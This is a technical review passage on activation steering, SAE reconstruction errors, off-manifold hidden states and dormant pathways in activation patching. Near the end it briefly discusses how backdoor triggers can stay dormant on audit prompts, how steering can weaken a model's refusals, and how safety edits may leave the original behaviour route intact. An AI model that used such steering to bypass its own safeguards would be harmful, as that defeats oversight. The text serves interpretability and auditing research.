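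### Directions that matter more than others

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that a state left its plateau sooner when pushed towards another natural state than towards a synthetic one. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from a state h to another state h₂ is h₂ − h, so moving along it subtracts part of h as well as adding part of h₂.

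Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two states unrelated to the original. They tested these directions at layer 6 of GPT-2 small on about 2 million tokens. Differences between natural states now had almost the same effect as differences between synthetic states with matching covariance, and both had more effect than directions chosen uniformly at random. Heimersheim has since written in a note on the earlier report that he is less confident in its result.

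Later experiments used directions that were more likely to be meaningful. *Finding features in Transformers* (2026) describes difference-of-means vectors for contrasts such as English and Mandarin. These vectors produced a response at much smaller angles than SAE features or differences between random states. In Qwen 3 1.7B, steering towards Mandarin worked best at a rotation of about 20°, where about 80% of the output tokens were Mandarin. The response inside the network peaked at roughly the same angle.

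Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim asked whether models respond more to such directions than to mixtures of them. They pushed states along two directions at once and recorded the movements x and y at which the plateau ended. If x₁ and y₁ are the movements needed along each direction alone, their model is

(x/x₁)^p + (y/y₁)^p = 1

With p = 2, only the total size of the rescaled push matters. With a larger p, a push split between two directions has to go further than a push along one to have the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, the average p was 2.42 for difference-of-means vectors and 2.28 for the most active SAE features. It was between 2.03 and 2.05 for random directions, differences between random states, and principal components. The difference-of-means result held in all six models.

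The effect is consistent but small. By this formula, an equal mixture has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as a single direction, which is about 6% further at p = 2.42. It would have to go 41% further if each direction had an independent threshold. The true effect may be larger, because the candidate directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, tilting the directions to a cosine of about 0.8 with the true ones lowered p from 3–3.4 to 2.3–2.6.

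SAE features act like random directions in one of the two 2026 studies and are privileged in the other, but both findings can be true. The exponent leaves out how sensitive the model is to each direction by itself, so a direction can have no more effect than a random one and still have more effect than its mixtures with other directions.

Distance from natural states is a poor predictor of how much the output changes. A direction chosen uniformly at random points almost entirely out of any thin region of natural states, whereas a difference-of-means vector points from some natural states towards others. Yet in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's main example, the random direction had less effect for at least 63% of the inputs at every angle. One possible explanation they mention is that natural states lie on a manifold and the network maps small off-manifold changes back onto it. A large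 change in the output also isn't necessarily damage, since a model that switches to fluent Mandarin may still be answering well.

### SAE reconstruction as a perturbation

Reconstructing a hidden state with an SAE also perturbs it. In March 2024, Gurnee compared the reconstruction error in GPT-2 small with random errors of equal length. The SAE errors changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence. This seemed to mean that the SAEs were losing information especially important to the model's computation.

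The choice of random errors explains much of this gap. Gurnee's errors were equally likely to point in any direction, so they are as weak a control as random steering vectors. Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison using differences between pairs of natural states and between pairs of covariance-matched synthetic states. The effects of these errors were generally much closer to those of the SAE reconstructions. They were nearly equal at layer 6, but a gap remained at some other layers.

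SAE errors are also more predictable from the original state than random noise would be. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original state predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. Independent random errors used as a control therefore differ from SAE errors in more than direction.

Large changes to a hidden state can have little effect on the output, as end-to-end SAEs show. These SAEs are trained to preserve the model's output instead of the hidden state itself, and they typically reconstruct the state poorly but change the output little. When Lee and Heimersheim pushed states along the SAEs' error directions, the KL divergence stayed low up to a distance of about 50 and then rose steeply. Two natural states at that layer are about 82 apart on average. Training apparently produced errors in directions where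 the state can move far before the output changes much.

Combining SAE features doesn't reliably produce a state that behaves like a natural one either. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built synthetic states that matched some statistical and geometric properties of real feature combinations. These states resembled natural ones more than simpler mixtures did, but they still had no plateaus around them.

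### Crossing from one region to another

Finlayson and colleagues propose that successful steering moves a state from one stable region, which they call a basin, to another. They trace a circle through a natural state in the steering direction and measure how much the output of a few later layers changes per degree. A small change indicates the inside of a basin, and a peak indicates a boundary.

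Llama's English, Chinese and Greek states each fell into a separate basin, and the English basin took up the largest share of the circle. When the researchers rotated an English state towards Chinese, the most probable next token was English in the English basin and Chinese in the Chinese basin. The steered state did not have to pass through a wide region where the output was nonsense.

The same picture suggests that steering doesn't have to be applied at every token. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the researchers moved only the first state of the response to "Why is the sky blue?" into a basin associated with refusal. The model refused the harmless question, and the states of the following tokens fell into the refusal basin without further steering. The single push had to be stronger than those usually used when steering every position. The refusal evidence consists of a few examples, while the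 language experiments cover thousands of tokens.

### Preference and utility under stronger steering

To study larger coefficients, Xu and colleagues separate how strongly a model favours a concept from how well it can still do the task. For each question they take two matched answers, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. Let P₊ and P₋ be the probabilities that the model gives to these exact texts. The preference log-odds are

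log(P₊ / P₋)

and the utility log-odds are

log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Suppose that the probability of the positive review is P₊ = 0.03 and that of the negative review is P₋ = 0.01. The preference is then 1.10 and the utility is −3.18. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.003 and 0.0001, the preference rises to 3.40 and the utility falls to −5.77. The positive review is now 30 times as likely as the negative one, up from 3 times, but the model is less likely to write either.

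The formulas assume that preference and task success are independent, and that succeeding means writing one of the two given answers. The second assumption is a serious weakness, because a steered model could write a third review that is just as good and its utility would still fall. Xu and colleagues also allow averaging the loss over an answer's tokens, but then the two "probabilities" can add up to more than 1, which leaves the utility undefined.

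Preference and utility were both measured in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with questions about psychopathy, questions about power-seeking, and ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench. Preference typically rose in a nearly straight line at small coefficients, then bent, and finally levelled off. Utility peaked close to a coefficient of zero and declined in both directions before levelling off. In some cases a slight push raised utility a little.

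Xu and colleagues also trained changes to the model's weights, multiplied them by a coefficient, and got curves similar to those for steering vectors. They point out that a steering vector is a change to a layer's bias, the constant that the layer adds to its output.

### What the decay curve measures

Xu and colleagues explain the curves by a loss of validity as the state leaves the activation manifold. Writing α for the steering coefficient, they model average validity as

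D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−r)

Here α₀ is the coefficient at which the steered path is supposed to meet the manifold, √L sets how quickly validity declines around that point, and r controls how steep the decline is further out. Positive and negative coefficients each get their own three values. The predicted curves are

preference = (aα + c)D(α) + b

utility = uD(α) + b′

In the first formula, steering adds to the preference in proportion to α, but the loss of validity shrinks the whole contribution. With α₀ = 0, L = 4 and r = 1, validity is 0.8 at α = 1, 0.5 at α = 2 and 0.2 at α = 4. If a = 1 and c = 0, the gain in preference is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8 respectively, so steering beyond α = 2 reduces the gain.

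At very large coefficients, the gain behaves like α^(1 − 2r). It shrinks toward zero if r is above ½, levels off if r is exactly ½, and keeps growing if r is below ½.

The formulas fit the measured curves well. R², the share of the variation that a formula explains, was above 0.95 in most settings and typically above 0.97 for utility. But the curves are smooth, and the preference formula has nine adjustable parameters and the utility formula has eight. A better test would be to fit the formulas on one set of questions and predict the results on another.

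For difference-of-means vectors in Gemma, the utility curves passed this test with R² values between 0.97 and 0.99. The preference curves did well on power-seeking (0.99), less well on AxBench (0.75) and badly on psychopathy (−0.14). A negative value means that the curve predicts worse than the average would. The curves for some of the weight changes did far worse, and one scored −12.03 on AxBench in Qwen. The utility curves for steering vectors usually held for new questions, but this doesn't explain why utility declines.

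Xu and colleagues assume that a manifold exists and infer the decay from the model's outputs, without measuring distance from the manifold. Any process that harms the output steadily as the coefficient grows could produce a similar curve. A more direct test would compare directions that move the state equally far but leave it at different distances from the nearest natural states. If the manifold explanation is right, utility should follow the distance from natural states more closely than the distance moved.

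### What later layers do to an oversized state

The levelling-off may have a simpler cause. Most current language models normalise a copy of the hidden state to a standard length before passing it to each attention or MLP block. A large steering vector takes up most of that length and leaves less for the rest of the hidden state.

Suppose v is as long as the original state h and perpendicular to it. After steering with coefficient α, the part of the normalised copy that comes from h shrinks to 1/√(1 + α²) of its former size, which is 71% at α = 1, 32% at α = 3 and 10% at α = 10. The residual stream still contains all the information about the prompt, but the next block receives a much weaker version of it. Luo and colleagues observed that steering vectors in practice are often at least as long as the hidden state, so this loss also occurs in ordinary experiments.

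As α grows, the normalised copy approaches a fixed vector, whatever the prompt was. The output of each block then approaches a constant as well, and the block computes roughly

f(x) = x + c

Finlayson and colleagues ran into this limit when they first tried to explore hidden states along straight lines, so they switched to circles, which keep the length of the state constant.

An oversized state is also harder for later layers to correct. Suppose an MLP adds a vector that is half as long as a normal state and at right angles to the current state. This rotates a state of normal length by 27°, but a state ten times as long by only 3°.

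Attention also changes, because an attention head compares a query from one position with keys from the others, all computed from normalised states. If the same large vector is present at every position, the keys become nearly identical and the head can no longer select tokens by their content. A position may receive too much or too little attention if it alone contains the vector. Attention weights depend exponentially on the scores, so raising one score by 5 multiplies that token's weight relative to the others by about 148.

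Some models also rely on the first token as an attention sink, where heads direct attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Finlayson and colleagues kept this token in place in their experiments because a hidden state without context behaved strangely and could have an extremely large norm. Steering at the first token might disturb the attention sink.

If steering acts at every position and the coefficient keeps growing, the next-token probabilities eventually become the same at every position and for every prompt. A model that always picks the most probable token would then repeat a single token. Xu and colleagues' preference and utility would both settle at fixed values, since the two reference answers would have fixed probabilities, and the preference log-odds would no longer depend on the question. This explanation doesn't assume a manifold, but it applies most clearly at large coefficients.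 The first decline in utility at small coefficients may have other causes.

### Degradation in benchmarks

Steering can also fail at ordinary strengths. Earlier studies had used only a few models, but Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

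Off-manifold states can't explain all of these failures, because one of the methods, DoLa, doesn't alter hidden states. It decodes next-token probabilities from both an earlier layer and the last one, and favours tokens whose probability has risen between the two. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of probability on true answers from 0.41 to 0.52 in the original Llama 7B, but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.46 in Qwen 2 72B.

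Da Silva and colleagues trace the problem to DoLa's assumption that factual knowledge emerges gradually across the layers. They found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers started to rise at the same layer, so comparing with earlier layers reveals little about which answer is true.

The other two methods do change hidden states. Function vectors add the average outputs of selected attention heads, and task vectors replace a state with one from a prompt that contains worked examples. Both gave very uneven results across models, even after a search of every layer for the best place to apply them. A task vector comes from a real prompt, so it is natural by itself. When it fails, it may conflict with the surrounding states, or the model may not store the task in a form that one vector can carry.

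Xu and colleagues' benchmark results come closer to ordinary steering. They compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors trained by gradient descent, at the same layer of the same model. They used two training objectives. SFT rewards the model for reproducing example answers, and RePS rewards it for preferring answers that show the concept. Another language model gave each AxBench output three scores from 0 to 2, for showing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

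| Model and vector | Psychopathy accuracy | AxBench concept score | AxBench overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unsteered | 50% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, difference of means | 53% | 1.16 | 1.06 |
| Gemma, SFT | 97% | 1.70 | 1.45 |
| Gemma, RePS | 98% | 1.70 | 1.56 |
| Qwen, unsteered | 50% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Qwen, difference of means | 55% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, SFT | 97% | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Qwen, RePS | 88% | 1.74 | 1.64 |

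The AxBench test has only 80 prompts, so small differences between the trained vectors mean little. The gap between trained and difference-of-means vectors is large, though, and appears in both the overall score and the concept score. Xu and colleagues also propose their own training objective, SPLIT, to preserve utility.

### Poor directions, entangled concepts and excessive coefficients

So far, there is more direct evidence that degradation comes from a poor direction or an unsuitable coefficient than from distance to the manifold, though these explanations can overlap. Researchers have varied the direction and the coefficient and measured the effects, but the benchmark studies don't measure how far the steered states are from natural ones.

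The comparison in the table supports the first of them. With the layer and the type of intervention held fixed, a better direction gave both more of the concept and better answers overall. But a poor direction also increases how far a state has to move. Suppose that v has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction that really carries the concept. To move the state by 1 along that direction, steering must move it by 2 along v, which also moves it 1.73 sideways. The sideways movement adds nothing to the concept and may take the state off the manifold.

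Entangled concepts cause a different kind of failure. If the vector for one concept overlaps with the direction of another, steering changes both, and the output may stay fluent while its content shifts in unintended ways. Such overlap is common. Of the 528 pairs of difference-of-means vectors in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's study, only 318 had a cosine below 0.1, although two random vectors in Gemma 2 9B typically have a cosine of about 0.017. Some overlap is expected because the set included ten natural languages and nine programming languages. Steering along directions unrelated to refusal can also weaken a model's refusals.

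Finlayson and colleagues provide the best evidence that a single coefficient doesn't suit every input. They steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese and counted how often the most probable next token was clearly not Chinese. With the best fixed coefficient, this happened for 11.2% of 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia. When they chose the best coefficient for each token in hindsight, the rate fell to 4.4%. On web text from other sources, it fell from 8.2% to 3.9%. More than half of the failures in each test therefore came from the coefficient, not the direction.

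Hindsight isn't available in practice, so the experiment also included a rule that pushes each state to the point in the next basin where the later layers' output changes most slowly. This lowered the failure rate from 11.2% to 10.6% on Wikipedia and from 8.2% to 6.6% on the other text. Those reductions are only about 9% of the possible improvement on Wikipedia and 37% on the other text, so the basins seem to be a useful but far from complete guide to the right coefficient. The experiment measures whether steering reaches the target language, but a Chinese token can still be a poor continuation.

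Steering sometimes failed even with the best coefficient for each token. Most of these failures occurred in the middle of a word, where the model continued the English word at every steering strength.

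## When does an unnatural hidden state spoil a causal conclusion?

A researcher who intervenes on a hidden state may conclude that changing the state changes the behaviour, that a certain direction carries a concept, or that the network normally computes its answer through that direction. An unnatural state can undermine the last conclusion without undermining the first.

Grant and colleagues therefore call a divergence harmless or pernicious only in relation to a claim. Their main harmless case is a change that does not affect the rest of the computation, and their main pernicious one is a change that activates a dormant pathway (they say "hidden pathway"). A dormant pathway is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural states but affects the output when an intervention activates it.

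### Changes that leave the output alone

Let ψ be the part of the network that follows the intervention, and X a set of hidden states. In these terms, the behavioural null-space from the first section is

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

This set can only shrink as X grows, because each new state adds a condition that a change must meet. A change that has no effect on a hundred prompts may therefore affect the next one.

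Despite its name, the null-space isn't always a linear space. If ψ(x) = max(0, x) and X contains only −3, then v = 2 is in the null-space, since −3 and −1 both give 0. Doubling v moves the state to 1, which changes the output to 1. So a steering vector that has no effect at one coefficient can have one at twice that coefficient, as happens at the edge of an activation plateau.

The null-space also depends on how much of the network ψ covers. Suppose the next layer computes h₁ + h₂, and an intervention adds 5 to h₁ and subtracts 5 from h₂. The sum stays the same, so the change is harmless to a claim about the layer's output. But both terms have changed, so the experiment would mislead anyone who wanted to know what h₁ contributes.

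An experiment sometimes needs an unnatural state to separate two variables that always change together in natural states. Suppose that a later layer uses only the sign of a variable b, and that b is 3 whenever another variable a is high and 1 whenever a is low. Patching b from an input with low a into one with high a produces a high a with b = 1, a combination that no natural input produces. The output stays the same, which is evidence that only the sign of b matters.

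### Many steering vectors with nearly the same effect

If adding a steering vector v to the hidden state makes a model more formal, and adding v₀ doesn't change the output, then adding v + v₀ makes the model equally formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this to argue that behaviour alone can't single out one steering vector as the model's direction for a concept. They approximate the change in the output logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities) by αJv, where α is the steering strength and J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the hidden state. Adding any multiple of a nonzero v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 to v leaves αJv unchanged, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect under this approximation.

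The proof covers only this linear approximation. J also differs between prompts, so a vector interchangeable with v on every prompt must meet the condition for every J. There may be no such vector, because a model has many more logits than hidden dimensions.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null-space by collecting hidden states from 200 prompts and counting the directions in which the states vary. In Llama 3.1 8B they found 57 to 63 out of 4,096, and treated the rest as inert. But 200 states can vary around their mean in at most 199 directions, so this method would classify at least 95% of Llama's space as inert whatever the later layers do with it. The directions in which natural states don't vary are also where one would look for dormant pathways. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they don't verify whether these directions match the null-space of J.

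The behavioural tests are more informative. They covered five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama and Qwen 2.5 3B. Adding a random vector at right angles to v changed the trait scores by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Chance would produce differences of about this size between two independent groups of 100 outputs. But the added vector had length 1, which may be short compared with v.

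In a second test, the added vector was as long as v. It moved the logits between 54% and 105% as far as steering did, depending on the model and trait, whereas a vector in the null-space would not have moved them at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the effect of replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But that replacement moves the state about √2 times as far as the addition does, so one would expect a ratio of 0.71 if all directions mattered equally. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73.

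The added vectors therefore seem to have almost no effect on a classifier's trait score but a substantial effect on the logits. This is enough to support the paper's practical conclusion that successful steering doesn't identify v as the model's own direction for a trait, but it is poor evidence that the model is insensitive to most directions.

### A patch that fires a silent unit

Grant and colleagues illustrate the pernicious case with a network small enough to check by hand. The hidden state has four coordinates, and three ReLU units compute

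- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a score above 0 means class A. Each class has two natural states, with mean [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] for A and [0, 0, 1, 0.5] for B, so the mean-difference vector from B to A is [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5]. Adding this vector to the two B states gives the patched states in the table.

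| State | Coordinates | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched B, case 1 | [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched B, case 2 | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
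| Mean of A | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both patched states score above 0, so both patches succeed by the usual standard. In case 1, however, the whole score comes from unit 3, which no natural state of either class activates. That result therefore shows a mechanism that operates only in the patched state, not how the network normally recognises class A.

Grant and colleagues' claim that the patch crosses the decision boundary only by activating this off-manifold circuit is true only of case 1. In case 2, the score comes from unit 1, which gives the same 0.25 for a natural A state.

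Case 2 reflects the natural mechanism only if the mechanism is described coarsely. It supports the claim that unit 1 can signal class A, but not a claim about what normally drives unit 1, because the patched state reaches the threshold only with h₄'s contribution, and h₄ is 0 in every natural A state.

### What the projection check removes

Grant and colleagues project the patched states onto the convex hull of class A. If the effect disappears, they conclude that divergence caused the effect. The hull here is the line segment between the two A states, [t, 1 − t, 1, 0] with t between 0 and 1. Both patched states project to its midpoint, [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], which is the mean of class A.

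The mean scores 0, so the network assigns it to class B, even though every natural A state scores above 0. The effect so disappears in both cases, even in case 2, where the patch used an ordinary unit. The check can't show whether the original patch used a dormant pathway, because any patch that projects to this midpoint would fail it.

The outcome also depends on the fact that the two kinds of A state happen to be equally common in this example, which puts the patched states at the exact midpoint of the segment. Along the segment, the score is 0.5t − 0.25 when t is above ½ and 0.5 − t when t is below ½, so it is zero only at the midpoint.

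Suppose instead that 60% of A inputs were of the first kind. The mean-difference vector would be [0.6, 0.4, 0, −0.5], and the first B state would move to [0.6, 0.4, 1, −0.5]. Unit 3 would again supply the patched state's entire score of 0.5. But the projected state, [0.6, 0.4, 1, 0], would score 0.05 through unit 1, so it would still be classified as A. The patch would then pass the check even though it works only through the silent unit.

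As with the weekday circle, the convex hull approximates the manifold poorly. It works better here to limit each unit to the values it has in natural A states. Unit 3 then has to stay at 0, and the score drops to 0 in case 1 but remains 0.25 in case 2. Grant and colleagues mention a similar safeguard, an audit of which ReLU units are active.

They also give an algorithm that tests the off-manifold part of a patch separately. It subtracts the projected state from the patched one, adds the difference to a range of natural states, and classifies the divergence as harmless if the output never changes by more than a set tolerance. In this example the differences are [0, 0, 0, −0.5] and [0, 0, 0, 0.5]. Adding the first to the four natural states changes the score by up to 0.5, and adding the second changes it by up to 0.25, so at a tolerance of 0.1 the algorithm would classify both as harmful.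 It tests whether a difference lies in the null-space, a stricter condition than avoiding dormant pathways.

### Changes that stay invisible until the context changes

A patched state may also produce the expected answer in one context and the wrong one in another. Grant and colleagues extend their network with a number c that represents the context and a third class, C. Writing u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the outputs of the three units, the class scores are

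- A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
- B: 0.25
- C: u₃ + c − 1

The network predicts the class with the highest score and breaks ties alphabetically. The patched state from case 1 has u₃ = 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The network predicts A if c is at most 0.75 and C otherwise.

The printed weights make natural states switch to C at a higher threshold than the c = 1 stated in the paper. A natural state has u₃ = 0, so C scores c − 1 and wins only if that score exceeds 0.25, which requires c > 1.25. For the second A state, whose A score is 0.5, c must exceed 1.5. The patched state gives an answer that no natural state would give whenever c is between 0.75 and 1.25, a range twice as wide as the one in the paper. The patched state from case 2 doesn't have this problem because it switches at 1.25, like the first A state.

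An experimenter who tested the patch only at c = 0 would see class A and would not detect a problem. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, one that lies in the null-space for the contexts tested but not for all contexts. Since nobody can test every context, they recommend reporting any divergence outside the null-space and checking whether results depend on the context.

Comparing all the class scores, instead of only the winning class, would give an earlier warning in this example. At c = 0, class C scores −0.5 for the patched state and −1 for every natural one. The scores don't always show such a difference, though, because a later unit could stay inactive until the context raises its input above its threshold.

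### Pulling patched states towards natural ones

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose changes how DAS learns which subspace to patch. For each intervention they take natural states in which the variables have the values that the patched state ought to have. The average of these states is the counterfactual latent vector, h_CL. With ĥ as the patched state, the counterfactual latent loss is

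L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The first term of L_CL penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The training loss is the usual DAS loss plus εL_CL, where ε sets the weight of L_CL. Gradient descent adjusts only the alignment, and the network stays fixed.

The first test of the loss used the Boundless DAS experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model. The task involves continuous quantities, so few existing prompts produced a state with exactly the right values, and the researchers generated a suitable prompt for each intervention. At small values of ε, the earth mover's distance between patched and natural states fell while accuracy stayed the same or perhaps rose slightly. This is the most realistic test of the loss, but the paper shows its results only in a chart.

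A modified version applies the loss separately to each variable's subspace and can replace the usual DAS loss. In the ten-class synthetic task described earlier, this version cut the divergence by more than three quarters without reducing accuracy, which was already nearly perfect with ordinary DAS.

A transfer test was harder. The researchers trained separate classifiers on four closely spaced classes and four widely spaced ones, learned an alignment on one group, and tested it on the other. The modified loss gave higher accuracy than ordinary DAS. Across 30 training runs, the fitted relationship was

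accuracy = 0.9885 − 0.342 × distance

with an R² of 0.73. A distance greater by 0.1 thus went with an accuracy about 3.4 percentage points lower. The runs used three different training objectives, however, so the objective may have affected distance and accuracy separately. The errors of the fit are also strongly skewed, which suggests that a few poor runs had a large influence on it.

Using an average as the target carries the same risk as the projection check. In the ReLU example, the average natural A state is [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], so the loss would pull patched states towards a point that the network assigns to class B. The loss is also the same for the patched state that fires the silent unit and the one that doesn't, because both are 0.5 away from the target and at the same angle to it.

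### Why a small divergence can still mislead

Grant and colleagues caution that reducing divergence lowers the risk of dormant pathways but does not eliminate it. In their own network, for example, the state [0.5, 0.5, 1, −δ] is at distance δ from the convex hull of class A. For any positive δ, however small, the state scores δ, all of it from unit 3.

Staying close to an actual natural state gives more protection. Unit 3's weight vector has length 2, so a state within 0.01 of a natural A state can raise that unit to at most 0.02, far less than the natural scores of 0.25 and 0.5. Large networks have a similar bound, but it may be too loose to be useful because a small change can grow over many layers.

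A learned patch doesn't have to be large to activate a dormant pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that patching one direction never moves a state further than copying the whole state would. A patch no larger than the ordinary differences between natural states can therefore trigger a computation that copying the whole state wouldn't.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how well distance identifies such cases. They planted units in four pretrained models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They set each unit's threshold above the highest value reached on any benchmark prompt, so the units stayed inactive on those prompts but an intervention could activate them. They then switched the units off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

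On a task about gendered pronouns, the distance to the nearest natural state and the local PCA residual identified these wrong-mechanism successes with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the misleading successes tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones. On a second task, about subject-verb agreement, neither measure exceeded 0.62. One likely reason is that a small change to a planted unit can change the decision, while changing it through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one. The AUROC of Grant and colleagues' algorithm ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

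Reversing the distance measures wouldn't make them reliable, because in one test greater distance did indicate more reliance on planted units. When Liu and Chen included failed interventions and looked for cases where planted units supplied most of the decision, the local PCA residual scored between 0.53 and 0.84.

Their own test examines what happens after the intervention. It limits each later MLP neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. This is much like the unit check in the ReLU example. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural range. Some of this success follows from the test's design, since it directly switches off the simplest planted units. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unnatural, the score fell to between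 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

An example from Grant and colleagues shows how such a combination can mislead. Suppose that a layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and that h₁ always equals h₂ in natural states, so the two cancel. The state [1, 1, 1, 1] gives y = 1 and [3, 3, −1, −1] gives y = −1, with the whole difference due to h₃ and h₄. Copying only h₂ from the second state into the first produces [1, 3, 1, 1], which also gives −1. Every coordinate has a value that occurs naturally, and yet the experiment credits h₂ with a role it never plays in a natural run. Such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, as Grant and colleagues note, but approximate versions may be more common.

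A penalty on later layers may work better than one at the patched layer alone. In GPT-2 small, Liu and Chen trained DAS with a penalty on unnatural activity in the later MLP layers. On the pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied mainly on range-breaking pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, but also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes still came from planted pathways.

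Planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how common dormant pathways are in ordinary models. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes from standard patching and DAS relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range. This is fairly reassuring, because the same criterion caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the planted pathways relied on such neurons. But it caught at most 2.6% of those that depended on unusual combinations, so the low rate in unmodified models is little evidence of how often that kind occurs.

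### When leaving the manifold is legitimate

Many interventions aim to control a model rather than explain it. Someone who steers a model into writing Chinese needs the output to be fluent, and it may not matter which pathway produces it. Liu and Chen accept that computation outside the natural regime may be acceptable when the claim is that a subspace is sufficient to control behaviour. Tanyel and Ayvaz similarly separate what a direction can make a network do from what the network does by itself, and a successful intervention is direct evidence only of the first.

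Someone searching for rare behaviour may want to activate a dormant pathway. A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, so the pathway behind the backdoor may be inactive on every prompt an auditor has collected. An auditor who kept all hidden states close to those from ordinary prompts could easily miss it. The auditor could instead train a steering vector to change the later hidden states as much as possible, then see what the model writes. The pathway is dormant only on the collected prompts, and an input containing the trigger would still produce a hidden state that activates it.

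Researchers also disagree about whether these pathways make an explanation wrong. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion that Makelov, Lange and Nanda proposed for subspace patching.

An intervention used to control behaviour still needs testing in varied contexts, because it can cause dormant behavioural changes that make it fail in some of them. Tanyel and Ayvaz also suggest that a safety edit trained to remove a behaviour may suppress it through a route the network doesn't normally use, and leave the network's own route in place. They haven't tested this, and their experiments cover patching, not steering or ablation.

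A behaviour that an auditor finds by steering needs following up, since it may be impossible to produce with any prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz list as an open question whether inputs can activate the routes their learned patches use. The answer matters most for a model that users can reach only through prompts. If the weights are public, anyone can apply the intervention directly, so the behaviour is a risk even if no prompt triggers it.

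## Can patching part of a state credit a mechanism the model does not use?

In the ReLU example, the patch activated a dormant unit by pushing it over its threshold. Subspace patching can activate a dormant pathway even in a network without thresholds. Makelov and colleagues described this effect in 2023, calling it an interpretability illusion because the output changes just as it would if the patched direction carried the concept. Other researchers reject the term "illusion". A November 2026 paper offers a way to measure how much of such an effect the network produces by itself.

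### Correlation from one direction, influence from another

A patch along a direction v can change the answer as intended only if v meets two conditions. The two inputs must have different projections onto v, since otherwise the patch copies nothing new. Moving the state along v must also be able to affect the output. A direction that carries the concept meets both conditions, but so can a sum of two perpendicular directions that meet only one each:

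- Along a causally disconnected direction, the inputs differ, but no later part of the network reads the difference.
- Along a dormant direction, the inputs don't differ, but a change would affect the output.

Suppose that the disconnected and dormant directions both have length 1 and that v is their sum divided by √2. If the inputs differ by D along the disconnected direction, their projections onto v differ by D/√2. The patch moves the state by that amount along v, and so by D/2 along each of the two directions. Only the movement along the dormant direction changes the output. Makelov and colleagues prove that the patch is strongest when v contains equal parts of both directions. With a mixing angle α, the state moves by D cos α sin α along the dormant direction, which is largest at 45°.

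Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units. It turns a number x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The unit h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant and h₃ carries the signal. The table shows a run on the input 1 with patches from a run on the input 5.

| What the patch copies | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
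| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

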